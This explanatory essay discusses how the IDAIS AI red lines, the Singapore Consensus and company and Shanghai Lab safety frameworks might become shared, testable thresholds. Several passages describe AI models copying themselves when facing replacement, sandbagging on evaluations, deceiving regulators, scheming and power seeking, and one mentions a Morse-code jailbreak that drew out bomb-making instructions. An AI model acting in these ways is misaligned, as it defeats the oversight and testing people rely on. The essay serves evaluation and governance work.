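# Turning Internationally Agreed AI Red Lines into Tests That China and the West Would Both Apply

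## What the agreed texts say and who signed them

In AI governance, a red line is an AI capability or behaviour that the parties to an agreement agree must never occur. Senior computer scientists and policy experts from China, North America and Europe have met five times since October 2023 as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In Beijing in March 2024, they signed a list of five red lines. Larger conferences in Singapore in 2025 and 2026 produced two versions of a research agenda, the Singapore Consensus, which includes red lines as a problem to work on. In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal launched at the United Nations, urged governments to agree on red lines. All of these texts carry both Chinese and Western names.

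The signatories agreed on wording, but not on how to test whether a model breaks the rules. An engineer in Shanghai and another in London can both endorse the rule that no AI system should be able to copy itself, examine the same model, and still disagree about whether it breaks the rule. To settle this, they would need a testable criterion, meaning a red line rewritten so that two independent teams could test a model and reach the same verdict. Such a criterion needs an indicator (the quantity a test measures, such as a success rate on a set of tasks) and a threshold (the value of the indicator at which a stated consequence follows), and the agreed texts contain neither.

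### The Beijing red lines

The participants in the first dialogue, held at Ditchley Park near Oxford in October 2023, called for red lines before they had written any. They recommended "clear red lines that, if crossed, mandate immediate termination of an AI system", according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, an announcement from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. Termination was to cover every copy of the system.

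They wrote the red lines five months later, at the second dialogue, on 10 and 11 March 2024. The key wording below comes from IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

| Red line | An AI system must not... |
|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance"; building new systems of "similar or greater abilities" counts as well |
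| Power seeking | "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" |
| Assisting weapon development | "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction"; breaches of the treaties banning biological and chemical weapons count as well |
| Cyberattacks | be able to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses" or in other harm on that scale |
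| Deception | be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or how able it is to cross any of the other four lines |

Four of the five lines depend on a word of degree ("unduly", "substantially", "serious", "consistently"), and the signatories set no threshold for any of these words. They also said the list was not exhaustive and intended to add to it at later meetings.

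The rest of the statement is a plan for enforcement. Governments would register AI models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. The signatories again did not specify these levels. National regulators would adopt globally aligned requirements, and access to global markets would depend on a country's rules passing an international audit. Developers and government funders would put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety.

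Two of the demands directly concern testing. The signatories wanted methods to "operationalize these red lines prior to there being a meaningful risk" that a system crosses them, and they placed the burden of proof on developers, who must "convincingly demonstrate that red lines will not be crossed". They named evaluations, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as ways to do this. Only evaluations are in routine use for today's general-purpose models, which is why so much of the argument about red lines is now about what an evaluation can establish.

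### Evaluation, capability and propensity

A model evaluation is an experiment in which testers give an AI system a fixed set of tasks under fixed conditions, perhaps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. They score each attempt and report a number. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example, which measures how reliably a model completes programming jobs that take human professionals anywhere from seconds to hours.

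The number means little without the conditions, because a model with better tools or more attempts may score far higher on the same tasks. Bengio and colleagues therefore want evaluation reports to document the system's version, its environment, the task, the success criteria and the assumptions that connect the observed behaviour to a real risk. They also want a description of the elicitation, which is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools or further training, to bring out a system's full capability. In *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) mention a case that shows how much elicitation matters. One system consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, and nobody noticed until after its release.

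Evaluations can measure both capability and propensity. Capability is what a system can do when someone tries hard to make it do it. Propensity is how often a system does something in given conditions without anyone telling it to. A locksmith, for example, has the capability to open a neighbour's front door but probably not the propensity.

Two laboratories could both properly test the same model against the Beijing line on copying and still reach opposite verdicts. The first might measure capability by giving the model access to a second server, ordering it to install a working copy of itself there, and counting the successes. The second might measure propensity by giving the model an unrelated office task, letting it come across a message saying it will be replaced the next morning, and counting how often it copies itself without being told to. The model could succeed nine times out of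 ten in the first laboratory and never try in the second.

In the Beijing wording, the lines on copying, cyberattacks and deception forbid a system to "be able to" do something, so having the capability is enough to cross them, however well the system behaves. The line on power seeking forbids actions. The weapons line concerns what researchers call uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with other available resources. The five lines therefore need more than one kind of test.

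### What Venice, Shanghai and London added

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the third dialogue in Venice in September 2024, added early-warning thresholds to the red lines. These are levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line or may already have crossed it. Chinese researchers in particular use the term "yellow lines" for much the same idea. A model below the early-warning level would need only limited testing. Above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, which the statement defines as "a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community" that the design is safe, and states could forbid further training or deployment until independent experts approved it.

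The signatories asked for much more than a test result because, they wrote, testing "only gives us a coarse-grained understanding of a model". This considerably qualifies the Beijing statement, which listed evaluations first among the ways for a developer to prove its case.

The Venice statement also came closer than the dialogues' other statements to asking that two countries reach the same verdict. The signatories accepted that national safety frameworks might differ, and asked states to work towards "mutual recognition and commensurability" between them. They wanted publicly funded research on verification, so that states could check a developer's evaluation results and, in time, one another's claims. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the version of the statement published in the magazine Noema, has an introduction that compares the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, where scientists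 from both Cold War blocs laid some of the groundwork for treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. However, the statement set no numerical values for its early-warning thresholds.

Earlier statements had placed the danger largely in the future. At the fourth dialogue, held in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, the signatories wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation whose head signed the statement, describes much of the rest of the statement as an echo of earlier meetings. It lists three requests: safety assurance from developers, global red lines that are verifiable and behavioural, and investment in systems that are safe by design.

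The Shanghai group wanted "behavioural" red lines, meaning actions that AI must never take, and an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Most of the Beijing list instead concerned what a system is able to do. Behavioural lines are easier for a developer to accept, since a capable but well-behaved model does not cross them. They are probably harder to verify, because a model that takes no forbidden action in a thousand trials might still take one in the next. Concordia AI does not report any attempt at Shanghai to reconcile the two approaches.

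A fifth meeting, held at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, also issued a statement. The Chinese and English versions are both in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news page of the university's Institute for AI Industry Research. This statement had a narrower subject, attacks that people carry out with AI's help. The signatories expected groups or individuals with minimal resources to gain some state-level means of cyberattack within a year. They asked governments and developers to jointly establish "frontier cyber capability thresholds that trigger pre-deployment testing and delayed release", and to fix these in a legal compact because voluntary commitments alone would not be enough.

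This is the closest of the IDAIS requests to a usable rule, because it names a field, a kind of measurement and a consequence. But it gives no threshold value and no common test. Instead, the signatories asked leading AI jurisdictions, especially the United States and China, to develop "domestic capacity" for evaluating cyberattack capabilities. The Chinese version uses *zizhu*, which is closer to "independent" or "self-directed". Two countries with independent testing programmes could each set a threshold in good faith and still measure different things.

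### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore documents have more authors and a more modest aim. An eight-member planning committee, including Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, prepared a consultation draft of the first document from the *International AI Safety Report* (a government-backed scientific review) and about a dozen existing research agendas. More than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed the draft at a conference on 26 April 2025. The organisers then revised it through several rounds of written and spoken comments until they judged that it contained the points of broad consensus.

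The second version went through the same process around a meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026, with more than 100 participants from 13 countries, and came out in July. Its steering committee had grown to fourteen members, five of them from Chinese institutions: Xue and Zhang again, Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Brian Tse of Concordia AI.

The more telling change is that staff from large Chinese AI companies now contribute. In 2025 the Chinese contributors worked at universities, state-backed research institutes and Concordia AI. None came from a large Chinese AI company, although OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all had staff on the list. A year later Bengio and colleagues listed contributors from Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, and two from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a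 state-affiliated body that helps to write China's AI standards. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of the best-known Chinese makers of open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify), are still absent. So is the United States government, though the British, Japanese and South Korean safety institutes and the EU's AI Office all had contributors.

Neither version sets a threshold. In 2025 Song and colleagues listed "developing technical 'red lines' or risk thresholds" among areas for future work, along with better benchmarks and ways to standardise test protocols. They explained that a developer would use a threshold by measuring an indicator, comparing it with the threshold, and taking a specific action if the model exceeds it. They also thought thresholds were a promising subject for cooperation between rivals, as when Boeing and Airbus share information about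 aviation safety.

Red lines are more prominent in the 2026 revision. The contributors ask for "clear, operationalizable red lines" as part of the work on loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way of regaining it. For biological and chemical weapons, they want uplift studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. They list "agreed risk thresholds" first among the needs common to every area. They also made a small edit to the description of thresholds, which were "useful markers for further intervention" in the 2025 text and now serve "as early warnings or red lines".

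That request refers to the chapter on loss of control, but the chapter contains no red line. It surveys experiments on component abilities, such as autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown, and cautions that these are early evidence about the components and do not establish that current systems could escape control altogether. The lack of a red line is consistent with the contributors' description of the document as a scientific consensus on research priorities, "not a policy document", and with their decision to leave research on AI policy outside its scope. Choosing a threshold means deciding how much risk is acceptable, and over a hundred people from rival companies and governments could hardly have settled that in a two-day meeting.

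The delay still matters, because the Beijing signatories wanted working tests before there was a meaningful risk of a line being crossed. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers can no longer rule out a "high" level of risk from biological misuse, and that some say the same about cyberattacks. They expect strong offensive cyber capabilities to spread within months, in some cases through open-weight models, and say that better evaluations of dangerous capabilities will also take "several months". For at least two of the five lines, the period in which the Beijing group hoped the tests would be developed has probably ended.

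The first and second versions both state, in almost the same words, that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or ...". The Beijing text demands that developers demonstrate that no red line will be crossed, which, by the scientists' own account, the available methods cannot do. Some of them, including Bengio, Russell, Song, Xue, Yao and Zhang, put their names to both the demand and the assessment of current tests.

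### The Global Call and the weight of a signature

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) is the broadest of the agreements and the least specific. Two civil-society organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign, which they launched during the 80th session of the UN General Assembly. The four-paragraph text, published with its signatories' names, lists dangers ranging from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment. The signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with the lines operational and robustly enforced by then. They want the lines to build on existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, and to hold all advanced AI providers to shared thresholds.

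The campaign leaves the choice of red lines to scientists and diplomats. Its organisers state that they do not endorse any in particular, but they give examples of two kinds. Some restrict how people use AI, for instance by keeping it out of nuclear launch decisions or banning mass surveillance. Others restrict what the systems themselves do, and these include three of the Beijing lines in slightly different words: self-replication, help with weapons of mass destruction, and offensive cyber operations. Rules about use need a different kind of verification from rules about system behaviour, because evaluating a model cannot reveal whether a general has given it a launch decision. Finding that out requires inspecting the general's command system.

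More than 300 prominent people signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Yao, Xue, Zhang and Yi Zeng, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

None of these people committed their employers by signing, and neither did the signatories of the earlier texts. Both versions of the Singapore Consensus carry a notice that contributors speak in their individual capacities. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the dialogues' signatories by personal name, with affiliations. The Beijing list includes Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, ByteDance's head of research, but nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Sam Bowman of Anthropic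 signed in Venice and again in Shanghai, where two CAICT officials also signed. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, appears on all three lists without an affiliation.

The Chinese and Singaporean governments have shown interest in the agreed texts, but neither is bound by them. The day after the Beijing group agreed on its five lines, its members presented them to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account by FAR.AI, an AI safety research group that took part. Singapore's government convened both of the conferences held there.

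The Global Call is the only one of the texts that organisations signed in their own right, and more than 90 did so. The Chinese organisations include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Zeng's institute, the Shanghai AI Research Institute and one frontier model developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). No American frontier developer signed as a company. That difference is easy to overstate, because Z.ai signed a request for governments to draw red lines, which does not oblige the company to run any particular test or withhold a model that fails one.

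## From a prohibition to a testable criterion

Legislators once had a similar problem with drink-driving. Before 1967, British prosecutors had to prove that alcohol had impaired a motorist's ability to drive. Police doctors asked suspects to walk in a straight line, and two doctors could disagree about the same suspect. The Road Safety Act 1967 created a separate offence of driving with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood, which could be proved without a doctor's opinion of the driver. China uses the same limit for its crime of drunk driving, so laboratories in Shanghai and London could test the same blood sample against it and reach the same result.

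The precision introduced errors, because blood alcohol is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the dangerous driving that people actually care about. A habitual drinker at 90 milligrams may drive better than a nervous teenager at 60, and no alcohol test will catch a lorry driver who has been awake for twenty hours. Legislators accepted these errors because they wanted a rule that police could apply and drivers could understand.

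### Seven things to write down

Drafters can treat an AI red line in the same way, by settling seven things before anyone runs a test.

| Part | What the drafters specify | The drink-driving version |
|---|---|---|
| Thing prohibited | A capability, a behaviour or an outcome | Driving after drinking too much |
| Harm scenario | The steps that lead from the prohibited thing to the damage | A driver with slow reactions hits someone |
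| Indicator | The quantity to measure | Alcohol per 100 ml of blood |
| Test conditions | The version of the system, its tools, the tasks and the scoring | An approved method, used soon after the driving |
| Elicitation effort | How hard the testers must try, and with what resources | The driver must give a proper sample, and refusing is an offence |
| Threshold | The value that counts as a crossing | 80 milligrams |
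| Consequence | What follows, and who must act | Prosecution and a driving ban |

A model can score low on a test for reasons other than inability, whereas a driver can't lower their blood alcohol by making less effort. The testers may have written poor prompts, or the model may have been sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. The model may also have refused to answer, and a refusal scores the same zero as ignorance unless the testers count refusals separately. If a criterion has no elicitation requirement, a developer can pass by testing lazily.

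Large American developers currently start from a harm scenario and then choose an indicator, rather than picking one of the many existing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and looking for a worrying score. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes the process. The Forum is an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so any consensus it reports does not include Chinese developers. Under this process, the developer works with specialists to write out how an attack would unfold and identify the steps at which attackers usually fail. The developer then tests whether the model gets people past those steps. If novices fail to make biological weapons because they lack laboratory skills, the indicator should measure whether the model helps novices carry out laboratory procedures. A virology quiz would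 be quicker to run but would be a weaker measure of the danger.

A more ambitious method ties the indicator to a probability. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), written largely at the organisation SaferAI, suggests asking a panel of experts which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of planting malware in an S&P 500 company rose by ten percentage points. Tasks chosen this way have a real-world meaning that an ordinary benchmark score lacks, but any mistakes the experts make will affect which tasks are chosen.

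### The words that block a test

Stuart Russell, who signed the Beijing statement, and eight co-authors argue in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) that a red line should be clear enough to measure, obviously unacceptable, and the same everywhere and at all times. They concede that a ban on advising about weapons of mass destruction is hard to make clear, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. At least seven phrases in the wording IDAIS published have a similar problem.

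| Beijing wording | Reading that few systems would cross | Reading that many systems would cross |
|---|---|---|
| "able to" | Succeeds reliably, as released, with ordinary prompts | Succeeded once, after experts retrained it and gave it tools |
| "take actions" | Acted unprompted in real use | Acted in a simulation, or on a user's orders |
| "explicit human approval and assistance" | Needs neither approval nor help | Can manage without one of the two |
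| "unduly" | Breaks a written permission | Gains more access than the task needed |
| "substantially" | Large gain for novices over everything available today | Any measurable gain for anyone over older resources |
| "serious financial losses" | Damage on a national scale | A loss that would ruin one firm |
| "consistently" | Misleads nearly every evaluator in nearly every test | Misleads one team more often than not |

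Drafters can make "able to" testable by specifying a success rate, a number of attempts and a budget for the testers. For "take actions", they must decide what counts as evidence. If only actions in the real world count, a regulator has to wait for an incident before declaring that a red line has been crossed. If actions in a simulation also count, the developer will reply that the model may have recognised the simulation.

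The phrase about approval is harder to fix because its logic is unclear. Suppose an engineer tells an AI agent to back itself up on a second server, and it does so without further help. The agent had approval but no assistance. Read strictly, the Beijing line forbids any system that can do this, which would rule out routine system administration. Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 instead used the phrase "without explicit human approval or permission", which would allow the engineer's backup. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), which quotes both texts, defines "self" as the AI system completing the whole process without human assistance. That definition is testable, but it covers only assistance, not approval. No capability test can settle whether a system has approval, because that depends on what people have permitted.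 A system that can copy itself when told to can also do so untold, unless something outside the model prevents it.

Even when a person approves each step, the approval may be a formality. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarises a closed session held in London in December 2025 with 76 experts from 16 countries. The experts observed that outsiders will always struggle to tell whether a human in charge of a military AI system is reviewing its proposals or rubber-stamping them. Human approval of copying would raise the same doubt.

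Existing experiments supply working definitions of "unduly" and "consistently", but these change the meaning. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) presents a test of how models rank competing values, in which another model labels risky actions. It defines power-seeking as "unauthorized expansion" of a system's capabilities, resources or control, which a tester can check against a list of permissions. However, an agent that uses overly broad permissions would pass, and "unduly" was presumably meant to cover that agent too. The same test defines deception as deliberately misleading humans to achieve the AI's own goals, while the Beijing line concerns the effect on designers and regulators and doesn't mention intent. A model that misreports its abilities to every regulator by mistake might therefore cross the Beijing line and pass the experiment. A model that deliberately lies once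 would fail the experiment but not cross the Beijing line, because it hasn't misled anyone consistently.

The American companies' documents use words similar to "substantially". The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that every member's threshold described the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material". It warned that such words leave the decision to each developer's judgement and make results hard to compare, and it suggested seeking consensus on what "significant" means. Nine months later, the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) repeated the suggestion almost word for word.

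Part of the difficulty is that published frameworks compare new models with different baselines: the tools of 2021, the online resources of 2023, or whatever is publicly available now. Suppose that novices complete 10% of a set of laboratory tasks with the internet of 2023, 25% with today's free AI models and 30% with the new model. The new model triples their success rate relative to the first baseline but raises it by a fifth relative to the second. Two teams could therefore agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the increase was substantial. A fixed baseline year keeps the standard from loosening as ordinary tools improve, but the Forum doubts that it can stay useful for long, since the surrounding risks also change.

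Governments have put very different figures on phrases comparable to "serious financial losses". Britain's National Risk Register treats an event as catastrophic if it causes tens of billions of pounds of damage or more than 1,000 deaths. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, uses $1 billion or 50 deaths. Even with an agreed figure, testers cannot let a model carry out a billion-dollar attack to see whether it works. They need a simulated network, and the criterion has to state what loss each result on that network represents.

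### Choosing the kind of limit

The table of seven parts leaves open what the threshold should limit. One option is to limit risk itself, as aviation does. As Campos and colleagues recount, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires catastrophic failures to occur less than once per billion flight hours, or once in about 114,155 years of continuous flying. One of their examples for AI is a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Such a limit applies directly to the harm people fear, and it keeps its meaning as models change. But the risk is hard to estimate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that aviation regulators have accident data and understand how aircraft fail, while AI developers have little historical data and may face failures nobody has seen before.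 A Chinese team and a British team could both work honestly from the same test results and still estimate the risk at 2% and 20%.

Computing power, at the other extreme, is very easy to measure but only loosely connected to danger. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 required. It sets the limit in operations because they are "relatively easy to define and measure". But better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation, and some very large models are harmless. The Forum recommends using computing power only as a first filter.

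Most developers have settled on capability limits, since capability is closer to the danger than computing power and easier to measure than risk. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the international debate about red lines as also focusing largely on capabilities. A capability limit does not account for who will use the model or what defences they will meet. For weapons, cyberattacks and copying, that seems a reasonable trade-off for a number that outsiders can check.

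A capability limit would work badly for the red line on power seeking. Any competent agent that can open accounts, spend money and rent servers is able to increase its power, so such a limit would forbid most useful agents. Russell and his co-authors prefer limits on behaviour, which apply even when a user asks for the forbidden action. The Beijing drafters were probably right to write "take actions" in that one line.

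A capability limit can still rest on a judgement about risk, as in SaferAI's framework. Campos and colleagues begin with a risk tolerance, the level of risk society will accept. They then define two kinds of measurement. A key risk indicator is a signal of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks. A key control indicator is a signal of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of malicious requests they stop. Whenever the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a threshold of its own.

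Fixing any two of the three quantities determines the third. Suppose regulators will tolerate a 1% chance per year of a certain attack, and experts believe that a model at the risk threshold would create a 5% chance without safeguards. If risk falls in proportion to the number of attempts blocked, the safeguards must block at least four attempts in five. If the best available safeguards block only half, the chance is still 2.5%, and the developer must limit the model to a lower level of capability. If developers cannot reach the required level of control, the framework calls for them to pause development.

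This also helps with the choice between testing before and after safeguards. A chatbot whose filters block every request for malware is harmless as a product, even if the underlying model is very good at hacking. Whether that "AI system" is "able to" attack anyone depends on whether the system includes the filters. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), member companies typically assess a model in two steps. They first compare its abilities with an "enabling capability threshold", the level at which it could do extreme harm without additional safeguards. If the model reaches that threshold, they add safeguards and assess whether the safeguarded version is acceptable to release.

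Measuring a model before safeguards are added is the better starting point for a test that two countries share. The result depends only on the model, whereas filters, account checks and monitoring belong to one company's service and are hard for a foreign laboratory to reproduce. This approach also suits open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove much of its protection. The drawback is that a well-protected model would fail along with an unprotected one. That is tolerable if failing leads to a second test, but much less so if it leads to a ban.

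Testers also have to decide whether to examine the model alone or with tools. Testing the model alone is cheaper and easier to repeat, but a language model with no tools cannot copy itself anywhere. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, discusses whole systems, including tools and interfaces, because most attempts to model risk would do the same. The drawback of including tools is that a team with better agent software will get a higher score from the same model. One solution is to run the test twice, once with a published toolkit that both countries use and once with the best tools each team can build in a fixed time, and to count the higher score.

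Finally, drafters can set one threshold or two. Chinese traffic law has two. A driver with 20 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood faces a fine and a suspended licence, and the criminal offence begins at 80. Several companies' frameworks also have tiers, with safeguards that begin, in the Forum's words, "well before intolerable risk levels are reached". The lower threshold, or yellow line, can use a cheap, crude benchmark and a cautious level, because a false alarm only means that the developer pays for some extra testing. The red line needs stronger evidence, because a company could lose its product over a false alarm. The disadvantage of having two thresholds is that two governments must negotiate twice as many numbers.

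### Does a concrete line still measure the danger?

All this precision could defeat its own purpose. Field, Douglas and Krueger (March 2026) raise this worry in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviews were about AI systems that automate AI research, which 20 of the 25 placed among the most severe and urgent dangers. The interviewers asked for views on red lines and, where relevant, presented the Beijing line on copying and self-improvement.

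Opinion on red lines was split, and even supporters saw problems. A forecasting researcher described the central one: "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the intelligence explosion it is supposed to prevent. "Autonomous self-improvement" describes the fear but is hard to measure. A score on a named benchmark is easy to measure, but a model might reach it without being dangerous, or become dangerous without reaching it. Others worried that drawing a line too early would block useful work and drawing it too late would not help. One researcher at a frontier company expected any threshold fixed now to look "pretty silly" in hindsight.

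Almost all participants favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far a company has automated its own research. Five clearly preferred these to rigid thresholds, often without being asked. But a former frontier-company researcher defended red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

The study is better evidence that the objection exists than of how many experts share it. Only 14% of those invited took part, ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts and recommendations, and one researcher did the thematic coding alone. The study also concerns self-improvement, the hardest of the Beijing lines to define, because it happens gradually and, as participants in The Future Society's session noted, AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems. The gap between what a test measures and the actual danger should be narrower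 for cyberattacks, where testers can at least watch a model break into a realistic copy of a company's network.

Still, the objection has force. Field and colleagues interviewed a professor at a Chinese university whose proposed milestone was a model that could write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. Coding agents now routinely produce programs of that length. If a treaty had used that figure as its red line, ordinary commercial products would probably have crossed it by now, and regulators would have had to either enforce a rule that few people still believed in or quietly ignore it.

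The usual reply is that one can use several proxies and replace them over time. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using computing power to decide which models need attention, then comparing each one with a reference model to see whether its abilities have changed materially. Its members' more demanding assessments can follow, starting with tests of the particular skills that attackers lack and moving on to simulations that run through most of an attack. Gaming all of these measurements is harder than gaming one. For biological risk, the Forum advises against basing decisions on a single evaluation.

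But layering brings back some of the old vagueness. The Forum also admits that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence shows that a threshold has been crossed. Two laboratories could run the same tests, get the same results and weigh them differently. For a shared criterion, the drafters would have to set the rule for combining results in advance, for example that exceeding any two of three thresholds counts as a crossing.

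Revision needs a similar procedure. British law kept the offence of driving while impaired when it introduced the alcohol limit, so the police can still prosecute an impaired driver who is under the 80-milligram limit. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which China and the United States have both joined, combines a general ban on toxic chemicals for hostile purposes with lists of named substances for inspectors to check. The members can amend the lists without renegotiating the ban, and in 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents. An agreement on AI could keep the Beijing sentences as the prohibition and put the indicators and thresholds in an annex that experts from both countries review every few months. Under the draft treaty on superintelligence, a treaty body would similarly adjust the limits on computing power as the technology develops.

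The risk is that revisions only ever loosen the annex. Some companies' frameworks already allow them to reconsider their safeguards when a competitor releases a similarly capable model without equivalent protection, and the Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many small increases add up to a large one. If either government could loosen the annex for the same reason, the risk it allows would rise along with the risk that companies accept. One defence is to fix the risk tolerance in the agreement itself and let the experts change only the measurements used to apply it. Campos and colleagues think regulators with democratic legitimacy should choose that tolerance. When they wrote in 2025, no AI developer had explicitly set one.

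## Thresholds already written in China and in the West

Since 2023, AI developers have published thresholds without a treaty, in safety frameworks that tie a model's test results to safeguards or to a halt. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of the companies are American and none is Chinese. In China, the most detailed thresholds come from a state-backed laboratory and a safety organisation, although one developer has now adopted them.

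### The Shanghai framework

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 and version 2.0 in July 2026. They judge a danger by three factors, which they call E-T-C. The deployment environment (E) is the setting in which people use the model, including its users and any oversight. The threat source (T) is whatever could set off the harm, such as a criminal, a careless operator or a model with the wrong goals. The enabling capability (C) is what the model can do, before anyone adds safeguards, that makes the harm possible.

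In a ransomware attack on a hospital, the threat source is a criminal gang and the enabling capability is skill at breaking into networks. A model with that skill is much less dangerous if the developer admits only vetted security firms than if anyone, including the gang, can use it anonymously.

The framework also uses the threat source to classify dangers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, AI45Lab's web page for the project, attributes misuse risks to malicious outsiders and loss-of-control risks to a model's tendency to undermine human control. The other two groups are accidents and wider social disruption. The Beijing lines on weapons and cyberattacks mostly fall under misuse, and those on copying, power seeking and deception under loss of control.

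Shanghai AI Lab first applied these ideas to real models in its technical report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). In it, red lines are "unacceptable outcomes" and yellow lines are "concrete threat scenarios" that could contribute to them. In the Beijing list, by contrast, most red lines are capabilities. Testers can look for a capability in a model, but they can't observe an outcome such as a crippled power grid until the harm is done. The laboratory's tests therefore relate mainly to the yellow lines.

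Each model falls into one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer must strengthen its safeguards and control who gets access. In the red zone, the developer must suspend development, deployment or both until the risk has fallen.

Version 2.0 keeps both kinds of line. It has separate red lines for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). The list omits nuclear and radiological weapons, although the Beijing line covers all weapons of mass destruction.

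### The zone verdicts of July 2025

The laboratory tested 18 models available by 10 July 2025. They included models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, as well as OpenAI's o4-mini, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a Chinese institution was applying its lines to American products. The laboratory found none of the models in the red zone.

| Risk area | Verdict in July 2025 |
|---|---|
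| Cyber offence | All models green |
| Biological and chemical risks | Could not rule out yellow for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Collusion between AI agents | No verdict, because a model's capability alone does not determine this risk |

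Every model in the study is now several generations old, but these verdicts still show how the zones work in practice. The biological verdict, "could not rule out yellow", is the hardest to act on because it is not one of the three zones, and a developer would not know whether to add safeguards. Two months earlier, Anthropic had also been unable to rule out that its Claude Opus 4 model needed stronger protection against weapons misuse, and it applied the protection anyway. A shared criterion would need a rule for such cases. The Beijing statement suggests one by putting the burden of proof on the developer.

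The heading "uncontrolled AI research and development" can also mislead a Western reader. In its experiment, the laboratory looked for models that appear to share their developers' objectives while secretly pursuing different ones. The American companies' thresholds mostly concern how far a model can automate or accelerate AI research. A model that is honest and very good at AI research could therefore be rated green by the Shanghai laboratory and still exceed an American company's threshold.

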